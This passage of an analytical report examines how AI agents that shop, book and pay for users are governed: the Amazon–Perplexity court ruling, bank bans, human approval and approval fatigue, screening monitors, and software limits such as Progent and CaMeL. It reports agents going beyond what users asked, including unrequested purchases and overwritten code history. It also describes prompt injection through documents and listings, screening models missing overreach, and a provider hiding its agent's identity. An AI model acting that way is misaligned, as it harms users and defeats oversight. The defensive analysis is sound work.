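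On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, vacated the injunction. To win under the federal Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers. The judges held that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", they wrote (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The Act is also a criminal law, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. Amazon's claim under Californian law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

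The judges also considered whether Amazon needed protection while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, they found its evidence that the Assistant might make bad choices to be weak and abstract, and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing.

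The case went back to the lower court with much undecided. Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, and the judges did not rule on tort claims, which are civil claims for harm. But a contract claim may be awkward to bring. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to the users who deploy them, not to companies like Perplexity. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves those users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. A shopper who has never read the terms could be held responsible for Perplexity's design decision.

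The law is also unsettled for agents that run on a provider's own servers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a site's servers directly rather than through the user's device. OpenAI's dots have their own cloud computers, and each Muse agent has its own virtual machine. If those machines connect to a shop directly, their providers cannot assume that Perplexity's defence would cover them. Two agents could place the same order with the same permission from the user, and only one provider might face a hacking claim. The agent on the user's computer isn't necessarily safer, though, because her browser may be logged in to everything she uses.

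The ruling also leaves Amazon free to detect and block agents, though one proposed bill would require platforms to admit them.

### What bans lead to

A ban may lead users to get the same help in riskier ways. If a bank offers no token that lets an agent pay a single bill, a user can give the agent her password instead, with all the risks of a shared login. Banks answer that they tell customers not to share passwords, that they block the agents they detect, and that read-only access meets part of the demand. Read-only access helps with budgeting, but it does little for a user who wants an agent to pay her bills.

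Bans also give providers a reason to hide their agents. Browsers send each site a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the software making the request. Software can give a false name, so the system depends on honesty. Ropes & Gray writes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. That made commercial sense for Perplexity, because it would have lost access to the shop if it had labelled the agent honestly. Amazon answers that the two companies can't discuss how an agent should behave while one of them conceals it. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that sites will get honest labels only if labelled agents can do something useful there. Hong reports that Meta is developing a standard called Poppy with Sierra, an AI customer service company, to cover how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's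 permission, but this won't help much with sites that use the label only to refuse entry.

Bank figures support the objection that bans protect incumbents. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3 and 5 per cent. The average US checking account pays 0.1 per cent, so a customer who keeps $10,000 in one earns $10 a year and could earn at least $330 elsewhere. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3 per cent on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Amazon has a comparable interest in keeping agents out. Perplexity said the lawsuit was meant to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day. EFF warns more generally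 against giving companies a veto over the tools people use to read public web pages.

Banks that exclude agents can reasonably reply that customers can still move their own money, and that a ban can be prudent even if the bank profits from it. Banks use cheap deposits to fund lending, so the Apollo economist thought a rapid outflow could affect the wider financial system. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

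An Amazon executive expected the company to find ways to partner with outside agents, Retail Dive reported, but complained that they often get prices wrong and have no access to shopping history. The complaint about prices is a fair reason for caution. Agents lack shopping history partly because Amazon's terms keep them out of the logged-in pages that show a customer's past orders.

The banks' and shops' motives will be easier to judge when they offer their own agents. JPMorgan is building tools to protect customers and will keep outside agents out until those tools are ready. If it then lets its own agent move a customer's savings but refuses an outside agent that identifies itself, asks for the same approvals and comes from a provider that accepts liability, safety will no longer explain the refusal.

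## The case for asking a person first

A parent who asks an agent to book a holiday cottage may not know what she wants until she sees one. She might turn down a house beside a main road, even though she never thought to mention roads when she set the task. If the agent asks before it books, it doesn't need a full list of her preferences, because she can judge the actual offer. This is the best argument for having a person approve each consequential step. The parent will pay for the holiday and spend a week in the cottage, and she knows most about the decision just before the agent pays.

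An approval is also evidence. When an agent bought a shirt that its user had only asked it to find, three companies held accurate records, but none of the records linked the charge to the task. An approval supplies that link by showing that a particular person accepted this item at this price and had a chance to stop the purchase.

Requiring a person's approval sacrifices little of an agent's usefulness compared with a ban, because the agent can still search, compare and fill in the forms. Scalable Capital, the German bank that accepts share trades from chatbots, already works this way. A deceived agent can't supply the approval itself, provided it has no access to the approval screen or the check. But the record shows only that the user agreed, not that she understood, and it may count against her if she later wants her money back.

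### How ChatGPT Wallet asks

OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, at first only for the dots of Pro subscribers in the US. Suppose the parent's dot has found four seats for $1,900 on an airline that admits agents. The dot can't pay until she has reviewed the order and confirmed it with her face or fingerprint, which the agent can't do for her. The card network issues the substitute card number only after she confirms, so a deceived agent has no number to misuse before then. Thieves who later break into the airline's database won't find her real card number there.

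The wallet protects her card better than it protects her from a bad holiday booking. She should be able to spot an extra seat or a wrong price from the items and the total, but she may not be able to tell whether the airline would refund the fare. She also has to keep track of her $5,000 limit herself.

Even after she approves an order, the shop's fraud system may decline it, because many shops tuned these systems to stop automated checkouts (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI asks sites to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, and is working with four fraud-detection companies.

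OpenAI treats user approval of every purchase as a starting point, since it expects users to eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users would approve these purchases in advance, with biometric checks and clear records of authorisation. The parent would then use her fingerprint to approve a rule rather than each order.

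Users may already be getting fewer requests for approval. In OpenAI's first checkout, they had to agree explicitly to each step of a purchase, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025), while the wallet appears to require approval only once. Visa, which helped to build the wallet, has described both spending limits and required approvals as controls on agents' payments (Schisgall, in *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*). Other companies let users choose. With MoonPay's PayBox, users can limit the agent to purchases under $100 or have the wallet notify them before any purchase, according to Fortune's *MoonPay launches universal AI shopping wallet for non-technical Claude and ChatGPT consumers* (2026). A notice gives users less control than an approval if the purchase goes ahead without their answer.

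OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, Constantin reports. If that changes, every purchase a user declines will cost the company money.

### Whether people check what they approve

Most of the evidence comes from programmers using Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97 per cent. Users could accept this many requests and still be careful. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user accepts 97, so judging users' care requires knowing whether they refuse the other three.

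Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's automatic screening, in which a second model checks what the agent proposes to do, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

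| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Screening model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the screening model let through, people caught six. Adding a human check to the automatic one would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a decline that security researchers call approval fatigue. Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking them less often would not have been enough to make them careful.

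The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than owners would be. Anthropic also published the result to justify changing its default. But even if people rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

Records of real work support the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by agents, found that reviewers approved more over time while writing 28 per cent fewer comments. Those whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was good. The paper favours habit as the explanation, on the grounds that well-founded trust would raise approvals without reducing inspection. That reasoning is doubtful,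 because people also check a colleague's work less when they have good reason to trust that colleague. The paper itself accepts that some of the reduction may be rational.

Many users turn off permission questions. In Anthropic's figures, 62 per cent had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a common language such as Python, which permits almost everything.

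New users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, but adds that some users may just be changing a default that didn't suit them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, although The Decoder describes the difference as small. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. That works for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but interrupting the agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

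The wording of approval requests also contributes to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in actual products show a raw command on a single line.

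A purchase is easier to judge than a shell command. It has a price in dollars, the user's own money is at stake, and a family holiday needs three approvals rather than hundreds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a general tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary information, but notes that it appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The parent will therefore probably be better at catching wrong flights than the testers were at catching dangerous commands, though we can't tell from the coding figures how much better.

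A compromised agent makes the reviewer's job harder because it may also influence what she reads. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed that someone was using a compromised agent to deceive them. It also cites work showing that an agent can execute a different action from the one the user approved. In another study it cites, people supervising an agent were better at avoiding manipulative interfaces, but their attention narrowed and the task took more mental effort.

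A company can test its own approvers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long approvers take to review an agent's proposals and how often they edit or reject them. The company would also slip in materially wrong proposals and block them before they take effect. If approvers approve these, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy states.

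### Asking only about costly or irreversible acts

The obvious remedy is to ask less often, and only about what matters. In the invented figures for the broad agent, approving all 400 actions a month takes $100 of the parent's time. If she prevented 13.6 per cent of the losses, matching the testers' rate, she would save about $41 of the expected $300. The rare $2,050 mistakes account for $205 of that $300. If only 20 of the 400 actions could go wrong on that scale, and the agent asked about those alone, she would spend ten minutes, worth $5, and save about $28 at the same rate. She would probably also be less tired and catch more.

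But someone has to decide which actions need approval. The assistant that removed a gym customer from a waiting list could not undo it, though the action does not seem obviously dangerous. If approval is required only for purchases above $100, an agent can make any number of $99 purchases without asking. Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* applies consent to whole workflows as well as single actions.

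Programmers can also let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, and have it ask only when it wants to reach outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that this cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent. It works only if someone has set the sandbox's boundaries correctly. Booking a holiday has little equivalent to a sandbox, because a booking takes effect in the airline's system at once.

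### Approving a plan

When an agent asks a person to approve a whole plan, one question replaces dozens, and people seem to take it seriously. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of those users presumably wanted a different approach and had not spotted a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

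The parent could approve "direct flights on Saturday, a cottage within walking distance of the beach, a small car" in under a minute, but that plan leaves out the fare conditions and goes out of date if someone else books the cottage. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions hold and asking again when the agent needs more authority. This is easy to apply to a price ceiling but harder to apply to "walking distance", because the agent has to judge whether its own substitute cottage fits what she approved.

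### Predicting what the user would say

Software could also learn from a user's past decisions. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that predict which data a person would be willing to share. Another system, Janus, first applies the user's standing rules, then passes anything those rules don't approve to an assistant that can consult her. A good predictor would avoid asking her questions whose answers she considers obvious.

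Past approvals and refusals can be poor training data for a system that predicts what a user would allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. When users approve 97 per cent of requests, a system that always predicts approval is right 97 per cent of the time but never identifies a request they would refuse. Refusals are ambiguous too. A parent who declines one cottage may dislike the price or may have decided against cottages altogether. The study recommends letting users say whether they are denying a single action or ruling out a whole approach.

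Users can instead write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing three designs: the user approves every action, a model reviews each action, or each action is checked against four rules the user wrote beforehand. It separates what a task requires from what a user prefers. For example, booking an airport ride may be part of the job, but the user may still want the agent to ask first.

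In the model-review design, the model allowed eight of 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The user therefore still had to decide on more than half of the actions, and whether those seven went ahead depended on the user's answers.

### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic made automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A built-in list lets through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. For the rest, a fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions.

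The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an injected command. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

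This removes nearly all the interruptions. In a sample of 10,000 actions from its employees' work, Anthropic found that the screening wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. One user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history. A model could easily make similar mistakes with purchases, since asking for somewhere nice by the sea isn't consent to a nonrefundable booking. A model that never sees what the agent has read also couldn't detect that the cottage is listed as 40 minutes inland.

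Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic screening. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users could choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

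Automatic screening also loses some of the evidence that made approval attractive. The record shows that a model allowed an action, and perhaps that the user once chose the setting, but not that she accepted this cottage at this price.

### Whether an agent that asks is only a faster checkout

Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that requiring a person to approve every purchase will not last and should not. Wagman calls an agent that needs this approval "a faster checkout button, not an agent".

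For the family holiday, that is an exaggeration. The agent still saves the parent an evening of comparing cottages, and three approvals at 30 seconds each take a minute and a half. The objection is stronger where the agent is useful because it acts while the user is away. An agent that watches fares for three weeks may find the right one at three in the morning, and the seats may be gone by the time the user wakes up. Someone who delegates the weekly groceries may also not want to approve each order.

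Wagman also imagines a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags without mentioning it. Requiring a parent's approval would prevent some of these mistakes. A parent who saw the dates would probably stop the flights, but she might well not notice that the bags were gone, because an order doesn't list what has been removed.

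Wagman would still have the agent ask the user in some cases, set out in the instruction as conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The user would approve the instruction, and most purchases would then go through without her. Wagman points out that payment systems assume a person decides at the moment of payment. This arrangement removes that assumption, so something other than the user's attention has to recognise a nonrefundable fare and stop the agent from buying it.

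## The case for limits enforced by software

Ordinary software can stop an agent from buying a nonrefundable fare when nobody is watching. For the holiday agent, a small program could check every order and reject any fare the airline has not marked as refundable. Even if the agent has misunderstood the parent or relied on a dishonest listing, the program's decision depends only on the order. It applies the same rule to the four-hundredth order as to the first, and it takes none of the parent's time.

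People who favour this approach would let the agent act alone but have a program outside the model refuse any action that exceeds the agent's authority, since they don't expect anyone to build a model that can't be deceived. The agent could then buy the cheap seats at three in the morning without waiting for the parent to wake up. But the program can enforce only limits that someone has written down, using facts it can check. If the airline's system doesn't report whether a fare is refundable, the program has to refuse every fare or let some non-refundable ones through.

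### Two principles from the 1970s

The approach rests on two principles that engineers developed for shared computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the first, least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine afterwards. In the paper's airline example, a reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings but can't print the passenger list.

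The second principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder warned engineers to be sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They also recommended refusing any access that no rule permits. Users soon notice a missing permission because something doesn't work, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed for years.

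*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it chose, what it puts into the request, how much data comes back, and how much authority it passes to another agent. Permission to send mail covers only the first level. The holiday agent also needs limits on recipients and attachments.

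Complete mediation is often missing in practice. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each tool call.

### Why agents strain both principles

The permissions an agent needs depend on the method it chooses during the task. If a parent asks an agent to find the school holiday dates, it could read the school's public website or search the parent's mailbox. Even if the system grants only the permissions needed for the mailbox search, the parent gives the agent more access than the task required.

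Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege has to begin when the agent chooses its plan. Let G be the set of permissions the user has granted, and A(π) the set that a plan π needs. The agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G,

which means that the grant already includes everything the plan needs. Only if it finds no such plan should it ask for more, settle for a reduced result or seek clarification. Current models are unreliable at this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

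Agents also have to use information from sources that have no authority over them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a report to a partner company's contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify that contact as Alice. But if a retrieved document includes a request to copy in Bob, that would add a new recipient, which only the user or someone she has designated can approve. The model reads both texts, and both are relevant to the task. Restricting a source to yes-or-no answers doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent checks whether a draft is approved for release, a single "yes" can send confidential data out of the company.

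A third difficulty is that an approval can become outdated before the action takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order waits in a queue while new evidence lowers its trading limit. A program that treats the queued order as already approved will execute it anyway. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority. An order approved under version 41 is then rejected at the last check if version 42 is in force, and the agent has to apply again. This works only if the last check happens where the order takes effect, because a check on the provider's server is too late once, for example, an airline has accepted a booking.

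### A policy for the holiday

A policy is a set of rules that software can apply to what the agent tries to do. For the family holiday, a short one might look like this:

| Rule | What the software needs to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Read calendar entries for July and August, and change nothing | A read-only token and a filter on dates |
| Buy four refundable seats, one cottage and one hire car for the chosen week | Orders with separate fields for travellers, dates and cancellation terms |
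| Spend at most $5,000 in total | A running total that includes orders still in progress |
| Send the dates to the grandparents and the parent's employer | Their addresses, taken from the parent's contacts |
| Send passport scans only to an address the parent has confirmed | A record of which files are scans and where the address came from |
| Do nothing else | A check on every route by which the agent can act |

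This policy would have stopped some of the mistakes in Wagman's example, including the nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend. It would have caught the missing checked bags only if someone had thought to add a rule about luggage and the airline reported luggage in a separate field.

Researchers have built four kinds of mechanism that such a policy needs: those for writing the rules, establishing whose agent is acting, checking each call, and tracking where data came from.

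### Deriving the rules from the task

Few people would write out an agent's permissions for every errand. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents a system called Conseca, in which a language model writes the policy and fixed code enforces it. The model receives the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools and some context that the developer has decided to trust, such as the names and addresses in an email account. It never receives the text of incoming emails, so an attacker can't use them to change the policy.

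In Conseca's worked example, Alice asks her agent to read her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca lets the agent send mail only if Alice is the sender, the recipient has a work address and the subject line contains "urgent". It blocks all deletions. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English that a person can review. Such rules can be crude. The agent couldn't reply to an emergency under the subject line "server down", but it could send a colleague anything with "urgent" in the subject line.

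The researchers tried a prototype on 20 constructed tasks, such as backing up important files by email. The agent completed an average of 14 with no policy and 12 with Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that barred all changes. Under another fixed policy, which barred only deletion, it completed an average of 12.2, but that policy failed to stop inappropriate actions. When an email contained an instruction to forward messages about security flaws, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

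That exception follows from Conseca's design, which depends on the policy-writing model correctly interpreting what the user wants and on the developer choosing the trusted context well. The model can't anticipate actions that depend on emails it hasn't read. If the parent asks the agent to "do whatever the cottage owner's email says", the model has to guess what the owner will ask for.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, replace the model's judgement with a calculation. Their system takes the calls in the agent's plan and finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. In symbols, it minimises

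Σ cost(s) × x(s),

where x(s) is 1 if the system grants scope s and 0 if it doesn't, on condition that at least one granted scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it permits.

In an invented example, the agent needs to list events and read the calendar's time zone. One scope permits three calls, including the one that lists events. Another permits two, including the one that reads the time zone. A third permits 12, including both. The two narrow scopes permit five calls in total, compared with 12 for the broad one, so MiniScope requests the narrow pair from the user. The calculation is harder with real services because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available calls are each permitted by more than one scope.

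Counting calls measures risk only roughly, since ten harmless reads count as worse than one permission to delete the calendar, but developers can substitute another measure. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their solution is unique. If one plan exposes the parent's mailbox and another sends her data to an outside company, neither needs strictly less authority, and somebody has to decide which risk matters more.

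MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. It can find the smallest set of permissions for searching the mailbox, but it doesn't check whether the agent could have used the school's website instead. Once it has granted a scope, it doesn't limit what the agent does within it, so an agent with permission to send mail can send the passport scans to anyone. Users must also still approve new scopes. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation between 18 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the type of user.

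### Establishing whose agent is acting

Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that an agent should have its own identity and act only under a delegation from a user. The airline's log would then show that a particular agent booked the flight on the parent's behalf, not that she booked it herself.

*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), proposes how such a chain of authority could work for a company. GLEIF oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for organisations. One credential would identify the company and a second would identify its finance chief, who would sign a third, called an Agent Mandate Credential, for an agent that moves money between currencies. The third credential would state which transactions the agent may make, up to what amount and until when.

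To make a payment, the agent would send the whole chain with its instruction. The payment company would check each signature, confirm that nobody had revoked the delegation and compare the payment with the limits. It would then make the payment using its own access to the payment system, so the agent would never hold the account credentials. If something went wrong, an investigator could follow the chain back to the person who authorised the agent.

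Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, and they should not be able to hand over more authority than they have. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that uses macaroons, tokens whose holders can add conditions but not remove them. Suppose the parent's agent holds a token to spend $5,000 on travel before the end of August. It adds two conditions, "flights only" and "at most $2,200", computes a new signature from the old one and gives the narrower token to a flight-booking agent. The flight agent can't recover the old signature, so it can't remove the conditions, though it can add more before passing the token on.

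Narrowing helps only if the first token is narrow enough. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for programming agents that sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output. Other agents that join the task derive their authority from that limit, so text they find later can't raise it.

Revocation has to follow the same chain, so if the parent cancels the main agent's delegation, the flight agent's token should stop working too. MiniScope does this for its own session tokens by cancelling those that depend on a permission the user has withdrawn. Revocation is harder if both parents have delegated to the same booking agent. A research system called VERA lets that agent keep its access as long as one valid chain of authority remains, so one parent's withdrawal would not end the other's delegation.

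All this depends on services checking the chain and on someone vouching for its first link. It also leaves open what counts as the same agent. If the provider replaces the underlying model, the agent's credential still works but its behaviour may change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour and a time-limited delegation from a person. It contrasts this with SPIFFE, an industry standard that identifies which machine or container is running but not which model. Practitioners whom GLEIF consulted suggest the simpler approach of checking at each step that someone delegated the power the agent is using, and worrying less about what the agent is. That would be enough to establish who authorised a payment, but would help less in finding out why the agent made a bad one.

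### Checking each call

A credential can prove that an agent may book flights without showing whether a particular booking is acceptable. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the call's inputs. The program applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try something else.

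Because an agent learns as it works, its policy has to change during the task. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list calls for summarising the user's recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

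Progent doesn't trust the model to judge whether such a change is safe. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent applies a policy change automatically if a solver finds that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions can't grow without it. A rule limiting posts to one Slack name, for example, can be applied automatically. If a malicious email then leads the model to propose a rule for sending mail to an outsider, the solver detects the new permission and Progent holds the change for approval.

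This interrupts the user much less often than asking for approval of every action. In one set of benchmark tasks, only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval. But it guarantees only that an agent's powers don't grow without approval, so a user who accepts every request can still let the agent build up dangerous powers. Successful attacks still fell sharply in the main tests, which simulated such a user.

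A deceptive listing can also succeed without breaking any rule. Suppose a swindler advertises a cottage that doesn't exist, at a plausible price and with free cancellation. The order has the right dates, fits the budget and matches the permission to book one cottage, so Progent lets it through. Its designers acknowledge that it can't stop an attacker who steers the agent towards one permitted choice over another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

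A check can also rely on a wrong description of a tool. If a tool called "reserve" starts taking a nonrefundable deposit, a rule that classifies it as harmless will let the payment through. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an explicit description of the data it may send and the changes it may make, so that enforcement software could compare the description with the policy. Someone would have to update the description whenever the tool changed.

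### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Whether the agent is allowed to email the passport scans depends on the recipient, and the recipient's address could come from a stranger. A rule that only checks whether an email address is well formed can't distinguish an address the parent supplied from one in a malicious listing. Information-flow control solves this by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as the agent works.

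CaMeL, a research system that Zhou and Zhang describe, does this by separating planning from reading. One model receives the parent's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the cottage listings and extracts facts such as prices and addresses. A special interpreter then runs the program, recording where every value came from and checking the policy before each tool call.

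If a listing contains hidden instructions for agents to send passport scans to a certain address, the planning model never reads them, so they can't add a step to the plan. The attacker can still supply false facts. Suppose the plan already includes emailing the scans to the owner, and the attacker's listing gives the attacker's address as the owner's. The interpreter tracks that this address came from an untrusted page and that the scans are private. Under the holiday policy, it blocks the email until the parent confirms the address.

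CaMeL is more precise than Meta's Rule of Two, which stops an agent from holding certain powers together unless the task has supervision or another reliable check. CaMeL can let one agent read private files, browse strangers' pages and send email, and still block a particular email that would combine those powers harmfully.

Useful work, however, often requires data to cross those lines. A real owner's address also comes from a listing, so a rule against sending scans to such addresses would block many legitimate cottage bookings. Someone has to decide when untrusted data may influence a protected action and when private data may leave. CaMeL depends on those release rules and on correct labels. If a scan loses its label when the agent converts it to another format outside the interpreter, later rules for private data will not apply to it.

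Planning before reading also suits some tasks better than others. A program can compare 20 cottages without the listings changing its plan, but "sort out whatever the airline is asking for" is harder to plan in advance because the next steps depend on the airline's message.

### When permissions get lost between systems

Each of the four mechanisms can work correctly while the system as a whole still fails. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. But the system issues the agent a general token for sending mail. The mail service checks the token, finds it valid and delivers the summary to Bob. To prevent this, the mail service must receive the limits on recipient and content, or another program must enforce them before the request reaches it.

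Several agents can also together exceed a limit that each of them stays within. If the holiday agent gives a flight agent and a cottage agent the same $3,000 limit, they can spend $6,000 between them. Zhou and Zhang propose keeping one record of the total and having each agent reserve money from it before ordering. The system must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or two agents could both claim the last $1,000.

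Retries can break the same limit. Suppose the airline takes too long to answer and the agent doesn't know whether its order went through. Ordinary software resends the order with the same reference number so that the airline can recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead order two pairs of seats on a different flight. Those orders have new reference numbers, so the family could end up with eight seats. Until the airline confirms what happened to the first order, the system should treat the money for it as possibly spent.

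If the parent withdraws her permission at that moment, the agent can't try again, but the first order may still go through. Only the airline can cancel it. And once the agent has sent the passport scans, withdrawing its access won't bring them back.

### Stricter limits on what nobody can undo

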